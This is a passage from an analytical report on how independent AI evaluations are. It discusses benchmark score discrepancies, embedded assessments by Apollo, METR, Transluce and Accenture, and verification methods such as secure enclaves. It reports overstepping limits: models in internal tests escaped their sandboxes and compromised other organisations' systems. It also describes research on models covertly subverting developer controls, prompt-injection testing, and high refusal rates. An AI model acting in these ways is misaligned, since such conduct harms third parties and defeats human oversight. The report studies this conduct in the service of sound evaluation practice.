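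The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all 180, and the model solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored about 16 per cent. The change of model probably mattered more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December version. The gap could have arisen without cheating by OpenAI or Epoch, but anyone who relied on the December score would have expected too much of the released model under Epoch's conditions.

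The held-back solutions allow a more direct check on whether OpenAI's access helped its models. If OpenAI had trained a model on the answers, that model should do better on the problems whose answers OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, the main set | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
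| Tier 4, the hardest set | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. This is reassuring, but the samples are small. With only 53 held-back problems in the main set, an advantage of up to about 15 points could easily go undetected. The results also don't settle whether o3 had such an advantage, because Epoch was still finishing the held-back set after OpenAI announced o3's score.

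Epoch has since changed its rules, promising to tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the start. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and published all results regardless of the score. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported a newer set of unsolved problems. Epoch's announcement, *FrontierMath*, commits it to selling access to the answer-checking programs on the same terms to all buyers, with no exclusive deals. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark, and Epoch discloses this.

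Epoch's work on the benchmark has also contained errors. In January 2026, it found a fault in its grader that affected one Tier 4 problem. When it regraded the old answers, it found that only OpenAI models had solved the problem, so the fault had probably lowered their scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released in June addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. An outside tester could therefore have been impartial and still reported inaccurate scores for more than a year.

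### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of conditions

Test conditions can change a score substantially even when the tester stays the same. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 63 per cent with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with a much more powerful one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's launch post gave 99.99 per cent. If the foundation had published only the standard result, the 37-point gap between that result and OpenAI's figure might have looked like inflation by OpenAI.

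The higher figure measures what Astra can do with the best available support, and the lower one makes it easier to compare models under the same conditions. OpenAI said in its post that its scores were the highest at any effort level. A customer who missed that note could easily have mistaken a best case for a typical result.

OpenAI also changed several scores after it first published the post on 3 September. Astra's reported hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent and then returned to 4.2. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83. Other changes helped competitors, such as an increase in Fable 5.1's score on a health benchmark from 56.6 to 58.1 per cent.

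OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the model and test settings often change in the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that better scores help its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

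The reversals look more like haste than a consistent attempt to favour Astra. Still, Forlini could trace the changes only because an internet archive had saved successive copies of the page. Chen suggested that companies explain what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score.

### Repeating published results

Researchers sometimes rerun other developers' tests when they introduce a model of their own. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored 18 published results for small open-weight models. Most of the developers' scores were close to the new ones, with a median difference of about two points, but two results on coding tests differed by about 13 points. Dream-7B, for example, had a published score of 57.9 and scored 44.5 in the rerun. The researchers attributed the gaps to differences in how the two sets of software generated or processed the answers. They had some reason to prefer lower scores,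 since they were comparing these models with their own, but Dream-7B also gained two points on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers reran all the comparison models under the same conditions in only eight of the reports, and took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation. A developer that copies a competitor's score cannot bias that test, but the two models' scores may come from very different set-ups.

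Outsiders often publish too little detail as well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results for GPT-5, 27 reported by OpenAI and 186 by outside organisations. For 202 of them, the record lacked at least one of two basic settings: the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random the response is. At least 175 of the 186 outside results, or 94 per cent, had this gap, even if all 27 of OpenAI's did too. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, GPT-5's score ranged from 84.7 per cent on the site LLM Stats to 98.9 per cent at Artificial Analysis, neither of which OpenAI runs.

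Test results can differ even when nobody has an interest in the score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. Some mismatches arose because the software had ordered the data differently. On one test, the official records contained empty responses that scored zero, but the same model gave real answers in the new run. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the scores agreed, and the rest probably differed because models choose some of their words at random.

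Someone who rechecks a developer's score should therefore expect a result that differs by a few points, and sometimes by much more. These studies give little sign that developers routinely invent results, but they can't rule out a small, consistent bias, because ordinary differences in method would hide it. They also mostly cover models that anyone can run, not the unreleased versions that developers test privately.

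### What developers and outsiders test

Developers and outsiders also choose different things to test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports from developers, published when models were released, with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the detail of the reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly).

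Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They collected release reports whether or not these discussed social impacts, but found outside studies by searching for those topics. A release report that ignored privacy therefore got a zero, while a university that never studied privacy was left out of the comparison. They also scored only how fully a source described its evaluation, so a badly designed test could have scored 3.

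Technical difficulty does not fully explain gaps in developers' reports, because some developers have reported less over time on topics they once covered. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting of environmental costs also fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although they had already shown that they could report these costs.

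The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing about it because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often ran only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or met a legal requirement. Developers paid more attention to sensitive content, which can embarrass a company and put off business customers. Ten people are too few to represent the whole industry, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

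Outside evaluators can test whether a model gives biased answers, but they need the developer's records to find out how much electricity training used or what the company paid its data workers. Only about 8 per cent of the developers' release reports covered data and moderation labour at all, and outsiders published almost nothing on it. If developers stopped testing and reporting, the public would know even less about these subjects.

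### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests and published the results in August.

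In tests reported by OpenAI (2025), the Claude models were best at keeping to the deploying company's instructions when a user tried to make them break those instructions, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to expose hallucination, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. On tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

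According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found that o3 behaved most robustly of the four OpenAI models it tested. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found severe misalignment in the other's models.

In-house tests did not always favour the company that made them. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations in which its staff had attacked particular OpenAI models. These attacks exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the test may have missed different weaknesses in Claude. In one jailbreak test, however, the automated grader's errors made Claude look worse, and Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for those errors. OpenAI disclosed both problems, which readers could not have found from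 the final scores alone.

The exercise is encouraging evidence that competitors can publish fair-minded results about each other. It does not show how they would behave if a large sale depended on the scores. Each company knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, so both had reason to be careful and perhaps polite. OpenAI warned that differences in access and in familiarity with the models prevented an exact comparison.

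### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look much worse than a low score would. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of their restricted environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account of the incident and said the breach had slowed its research. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, which Charnock and colleagues describe. Models had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

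Anthropic acknowledged that its incidents had initially gone undetected. Charnock and colleagues also cite an NPR report from August about a similar case at Meta, where a misconfigured test environment let a model reach the internet and compromise another company's systems.

An outside evaluator sending prompts through an API would probably not have found these incidents, because they happened inside the developers' own testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures therefore support the case for in-house investigation, but they are weaker evidence that developers will publish whatever they find. The incidents affected other organisations, which might eventually have noticed and complained if the developers had stayed silent. A developer would not face that risk if it kept quiet about a failed test on a private server.

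In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in developers' internal monitoring, including some that the developer had not known about. Not every company has admitted problems promptly. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had artificially raised the scores of Llama 4, one of the models for which it had tested private variants. Forlini reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. His statement is much stronger evidence of bias than a gap between two scores, but it rests on inside knowledge, not a rerun of the test.

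None of these comparisons tracks a testing tool before and after a developer bought it. FrontierMath comes closest, but OpenAI commissioned and owned the problems from the start, so there are no results from an earlier owner to compare. The evidence shows that test conditions can change scores greatly and that developers sometimes hide or misstate results, but not how much of either problem comes from owning the tool. Meta could have misreported its scores no matter who owned the software.

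## How outside evaluators depend on developers without being owned by them

A developer can influence an evaluator without owning it or its software. The evaluator may need the developer's money, models or permission to publish, and some of the evaluator's staff may hope to work for the developer. These ties became easier to examine in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI arranged embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

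### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty's evaluators will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. They will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and question the people building it.

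Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Reuters, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026). The money is for building capacity, so probably only part of it will pay for tests of Anthropic's models.

The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they were forming a joint business group around Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this its largest deployment ever. The companies were also developing products for banks, healthcare and government. Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, contractor and business partner. Its assessments will be second-party evaluations, although Anthropic calls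 them independent.

Accenture's business helping clients use Claude gives it a stake in the evaluation results even if Anthropic never pressures it. Suppose, using invented figures, that Accenture earns $20 million a year from evaluating Claude and $300 million from helping clients use it. If a harsh report led clients to cancel a tenth of that work, Accenture would lose $30 million, more than its entire evaluation fee. Paying Accenture a flat evaluation fee in advance would not remove this stake.

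When Anthropic announced that it would pay for the evaluation directly, it acknowledged that this was not ideal and said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, though neither source of funding exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

There are reasonable arguments for going ahead anyway. Waiting for a common fund could have delayed the work for years, and Accenture can probably hire and train more evaluators than a non-profit that depends on donations. Its consultants also know how companies use AI, and someone who has installed agents at a bank might think of attacks that a research laboratory would miss. Accenture's other clients rely on its advice, so it could lose business if it approved a model that later failed them. Anthropic has also given a team from METR employee-like access and is in early discussions with several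 other organisations, so it isn't relying on Accenture alone.

These arguments are good reasons for a developer to pay an evaluator directly until something better exists, but weaker reasons to choose one that also sells services built on the developer's models. Anthropic could have offered the money to a firm that doesn't sell such services, though it might have struggled to find one of similar size.

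### OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators

OpenAI's pilot shows what a developer can control when evaluators depend on it mainly for access. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and the public had recently learned how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

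*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes each outside evaluator's work with OpenAI, quoting the announcements. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

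OpenAI says evaluators receive the resources their work requires, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This would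 probably discourage an engineer who wanted to report a problem that managers had ignored.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz considers the pilot valuable and the evaluators well chosen, but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents it as meeting different commitments, made under the White House Accord.

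Limits on access matter because problems can arise at any stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A developer that let evaluators see only the finished model could therefore get an honest, favourable report and still have a serious problem.

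### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. A Transluce team will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The team can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It will also get selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe.

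Transluce and its staff will take no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides the workspace, devices and other infrastructure. OpenAI has sound security reasons for this, but a company can usually see what people do on its computers. If OpenAI monitored these devices, it could learn how Transluce looks for deception and train later models to pass the same tests. Transluce's announcement does not say whether OpenAI will monitor the devices.

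OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Under the US rule for toy laboratories, a manufacturer that can hire or dismiss a laboratory's staff controls the laboratory. OpenAI has less power because it can only turn people down, but it could still keep out a well-qualified critic by giving an acceptable reason.

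Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two organisations have not settled the details.

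The pilot gives Transluce a chance to check tests that a developer owns, and the most important term for this may be Transluce's right to use some of its own tools and evaluations. Suppose OpenAI's staff had tested the hotel agent and found leaks on 3 per cent of pages. If Transluce reran their test, it would probably get about 3 per cent too. If it instead wrote its own attacks and the agent leaked on 9 per cent of pages, it would have evidence that OpenAI's test was too easy. But OpenAI chooses which of its tests Transluce can review, so a favourable report on those would not show that the others were equally good.

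### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI will see the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The second restriction covers much of what embedded assessments are supposed to reveal. Outsiders can already test released models, but they depend on these assessments to learn how a model behaves in internal use. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its users far more often than the released one, it could not tell the public. It would tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee could make OpenAI fix the problem, but customers and legislators would not know about it.

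Apollo's terms are similar in some respects. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm this, or need to find the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and Apollo could not find the records, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing but not that the monitor had been off.

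Both evaluators can disclose such limits. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also use AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, to record its working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the agreement.

This right makes it harder for a developer to conceal bad results by not reporting them. In Dye's model, sellers with bad results can keep quiet because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who never ran a test. Readers who see a note that OpenAI removed evidence at least know that the evidence exists. They still can't be sure that it was bad, because OpenAI might have removed it to protect a trade secret. The more often OpenAI redacts harmless material, the less readers can infer from any particular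 redaction.

Apollo has already complained about its access. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

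OpenAI's description of the first stage mentions selected public and unreleased models, which seems broader than the access Meinke says Apollo is getting. The assessment has two stages, so OpenAI may intend to widen access later. If access stays as narrow as Meinke says, Apollo will struggle to examine the four claims it planned to: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests could not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. One part of one model's training could provide some evidence about the first claim, but very little about models in internal use.

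OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to the principles for outside assessors that it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Some delay is sensible when a report describes an attack that criminals could copy. For other findings, a delay can make the report much less useful, because the leading developers release new models so often that even two months could leave it describing an outdated model.

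Developers had some control over publication before embedded assessments became common. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public version itself. This arrangement lets a company keep non-public facts out of the report but not choose its conclusion, although critics can more easily dismiss a conclusion without its supporting facts.

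### Jobs, donations and investments

Some ties between evaluators and developers are personal rather than contractual. Bak-Coleman's two posts on the AI Evaluator Forum describe evaluators who move between testing organisations and developers, and donors whose wealth may come from AI companies. Examples include the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic and the donations Transluce receives from developers' employees.

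A developer cannot easily use these ties to obtain a particular result. Anthropic does not control its employees' donations, and employees may give to Transluce because they want it to be strict with Anthropic. The more likely effect is the gradual bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors. An evaluator who expects to join Anthropic next year may find its explanations a little more convincing than an evaluator with no such plans would.

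Goodfire has closer financial links with developers. Anthropic invested in the company in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing models made by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has an investor that might gain if OpenAI looked bad, while anyone hoping for another offer would want OpenAI to be pleased with the work.

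The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, because few companies turn down that much money. But its role in the pilot looks less like outside evaluation than the other roles do. Its staff will use Goodfire's own platform to analyse models, and their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

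Evaluators have mostly answered criticism of such ties by disclosing them, as METR did with the job talks and Transluce does with its donations. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. If they are long enough, these periods could close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's question about employment.

Disclosure helps a critic like Bak-Coleman, who found much of his evidence in what the evaluators had published. It may help ordinary readers less. Bond investors did not correct for Moody's bias towards its shareholders' companies, and a bank reading a report on an OpenAI model is no better placed to judge how much a job offer affected the report.

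### The Forum's five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting out its minimum conditions for embedded assessments. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. The table compares the five conditions with the arrangements for Accenture and Transluce.

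| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership by frontier companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings, and full editorial control | Not met, because of the existing business | Mostly met, apart from limits on publication |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Partly met: METR also has access | Met: OpenAI chose four |
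| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with narrow redactions and direct contact with the board | Details not settled | Partly met: direct contact, but broad limits on publication |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Doubtful, since Anthropic pays directly | Partly met: no fee to lose, but OpenAI decides on future access |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Promised | Not met |

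Accenture should have access to more evidence than Transluce, but it also has more reason to be lenient. Transluce has little financial reason to please OpenAI, but OpenAI can withhold evidence from it. A developer could satisfy critics of either arrangement by pointing to its strengths, so it is worth checking both the evaluator's independence and its access before relying on its report.

OpenAI's limits on publication also go further than the Forum would permit. Under the third condition, the company should have a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement allows OpenAI to request the removal of "other non-public information", which could describe almost anything the team sees. The ban on publishing results about internal models rules out a whole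 subject in advance, which goes beyond redaction.

Apollo and METR also fall short on access, Apollo because of the restrictions on talking to staff and METR because its first assessment covers a single training run. Goodfire is the hardest to judge because the Forum says frontier companies should not own an embedded evaluator but sets no minimum stake that would count as ownership. The toy rule sets that minimum at 10 per cent.

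Some signatories' organisations accepted terms that do not meet the conditions. Steinhardt signed the letter in September, and Transluce agreed to much narrower access in November. The agreement is easy to defend as a first step, particularly as Transluce openly described it as one. But it also shows how strong OpenAI's position was, since an evaluator that refused inadequate access might have got none, and OpenAI could have offered the place to someone less demanding.

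### What each tie lets a developer do

Control of access gives a developer the most power over tests of its unreleased models. The developer can prevent a test or narrow it until little can be learned from it, and can do so just as easily when the evaluator takes no money. Control of publication gives the developer the next most power. The evaluator can still discover a problem and tell the developer's board, but outsiders may not find out.

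Payment and other business come third because they give an evaluator a reason to be lenient without forcing it to be. Accenture could still write a harsh report about Claude and accept the loss of business. Jobs, donations and minority investments usually give a developer even less direct control, but they are also the hardest to remove, because an evaluator can refuse a fee more easily than it can find experts who have never worked for a developer and never will.

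This order applies to internal models. Once a model is sold to the public, its developer has much less control over access and publication, because anyone can pay to test it and publish the results. Payment then matters more, since the developer's remaining influence depends largely on what it can offer the tester.

Owning the tools adds little to OpenAI's power over embedded evaluators. OpenAI says outside teams have used their own methods on early versions of its models since GPT-4. Those teams still needed the company to give them access to the models. Similarly, Goodfire owns its platform but can't analyse the inner workings of an OpenAI model unless OpenAI gives it access to them.

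Owning the evaluation tool matters more for tests that OpenAI could not otherwise influence. OpenAI has no say in whether a bank tests an agent built on Claude or publishes the result. But if the bank uses Promptfoo with its default settings, OpenAI's models and servers supply the attacks and grade the responses. Controlling access to its own models would not give OpenAI that influence over a competitor's results.

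Tool ownership is also harder to notice than a refusal of access. When OpenAI refuses Transluce access, Transluce knows and can tell the public. A bank that relies on a lenient default grader sees only that its agent passed, and has no reason to complain.

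## Ways to check results from tools a developer owns

The bank could check whether the default grader is lenient by having another grader mark the same responses. Several safeguards allow checks like this without changing who owns the tool. Some reveal how the owner designed a test, and others reveal results a developer would prefer to leave out.

### Open code and the people who maintain it

If OpenAI made the grading instructions in Promptfoo's public code more lenient, users could compare versions to see what had changed, and the open licence would let them restore the old instructions. This makes biased defaults hard to hide, except in the attacks and grading that run on Promptfoo's own servers.

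The licence gives users no say in what OpenAI develops next and does not require OpenAI to publish the version of Promptfoo that it builds into Frontier. OpenAI could leave the public code unchanged and add its best new attacks only to the product it sells. The free version already limits red-teaming to a set number of probes, according to the investment-research site Sacra.

Users who dislike OpenAI's decisions can maintain their own copy of Promptfoo, called a fork. Making the copy takes minutes, but someone then has to add new attacks, fix security holes and keep up with changes to the models it connects to. Promptfoo's GitHub page shows 8,187 sets of changes to the code. Webster and D'Angelo's team had 23 people, not all of them engineers. If three engineers could keep a fork usable, at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $600,000 a year. Few banks would pay that much to avoid defaults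 they can change in the settings, but ten banks could share a fork for $60,000 a year each.

Apollo Research, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, tried Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, for three months and then dropped its own internal framework, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports this and adds that METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect. The institute released Inspect's code in May 2024, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. A serious evaluation also needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a record of calls to the models, and enough computing power, so a free framework provides only part of what an evaluator needs.

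Inspect has the same licence as Promptfoo, but the organisation that released it doesn't sell models. It is less clear who maintains Inspect now, but the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, seem to share the work. The September 2026 release, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), lists the institute as author. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder at Meridian, and Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools.

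Anthropic developed Petri, released it in October 2025, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One AI model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research, so it came to rely on a tool from a company whose models it tests.

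Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". Meridian Labs now publishes the updates, and its version of Petri runs on Inspect. An organisation with no models to sell now chooses Petri's defaults and decides what to build next, which an open licence alone can't ensure. OpenAI could likewise hand over development of Promptfoo's public code and keep the paid product.

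Some ties to the developer could remain after such a transfer. Users can still choose Claude models as both auditor and judge when testing Claude, and Anthropic did not announce who would pay for Petri's upkeep. Neither the licence nor the transfer prevents a developer from publishing only some of its results.

### Secret test questions

Open code also shows developers which attacks to train against. A university could avoid this, as Scale did in its rankings, by writing new hotel pages and keeping them secret.

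Like Scale's questions, the pages usually stop being secret at the first test, because they go to the developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that a developer can promise not to store the pages or train on them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and even a careful developer could let them into its training data by accident. Keeping the answers secret gives little protection in a prompt-injection test, because the right response is always to ignore the hidden instruction. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do not adequately protect evaluators' private material.

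One response is to hold some questions in reserve. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, has a set of prompts that no model has ever processed. The university could write 2,000 hotel pages, divide them at random into two sets of 1,000, and use only the first set for a year. It could then test the current agent on both. If the agent leaked on 3 per cent of the used pages and 7 per cent of the reserved ones, the gap would be about four times its standard error, and would probably be due to training on the used pages rather than chance. With only 200 pages in each set, the same gap could plausibly be due to chance.

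Outsiders can't correct questions they can't see, which may be one reason the errors in FrontierMath lasted so long. Publishing each set of questions once it is no longer in use would let others check the evaluator's work, but too late to help anyone who had relied on the scores.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic records

A secure enclave can hide the questions from the developer even while the developer's model is answering them. An enclave is a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash, a short code calculated from the software the enclave is running. Anyone with the same software can calculate the hash and check that it matches.

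Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on unused AILuminate prompts. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. In their design, both sides first check the hash. The developer then sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator its encrypted questions, and the test starts only after each has approved the other's code. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the enclave limits that part to a list of operations that can't send data out.

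OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see AVERI's prompts or the model's responses, and AVERI could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote PySyft, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on public material. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also used the new system, with its own questions about harmful content.

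The pilot fell short of the design in ways that favoured Google. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect or restrict. Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The method is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer. AVERI still had to trust Google, though less than it would have in an ordinary test.

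Well-configured enclaves add little computing time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that enclaves on recent chips slowed models by about 1 to 3 per cent when well configured, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in the field, and did not test whether the protection holds. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle.

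An enclave can also produce a public record of a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that hashes the model, the test code and the questions, signs the hashes together with the result, and posts them to a public log. Changing even one question would change the corresponding hash. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the log, but the design lets a customer later confirm that the model answering their prompts is the one that was tested. A record like this would have shown at once that OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores for o3 came from different versions of the model.

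The prototype was expensive because its enclaves could not use graphics chips (GPUs), which run AI models much faster than ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. If the hotel test used a million tokens, it would cost $58 in the enclave, compared with $1.20 on a GPU, and would take about six days on one enclave machine. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the fuller version. The newer enclaves avoid most of this expense because they include GPUs.

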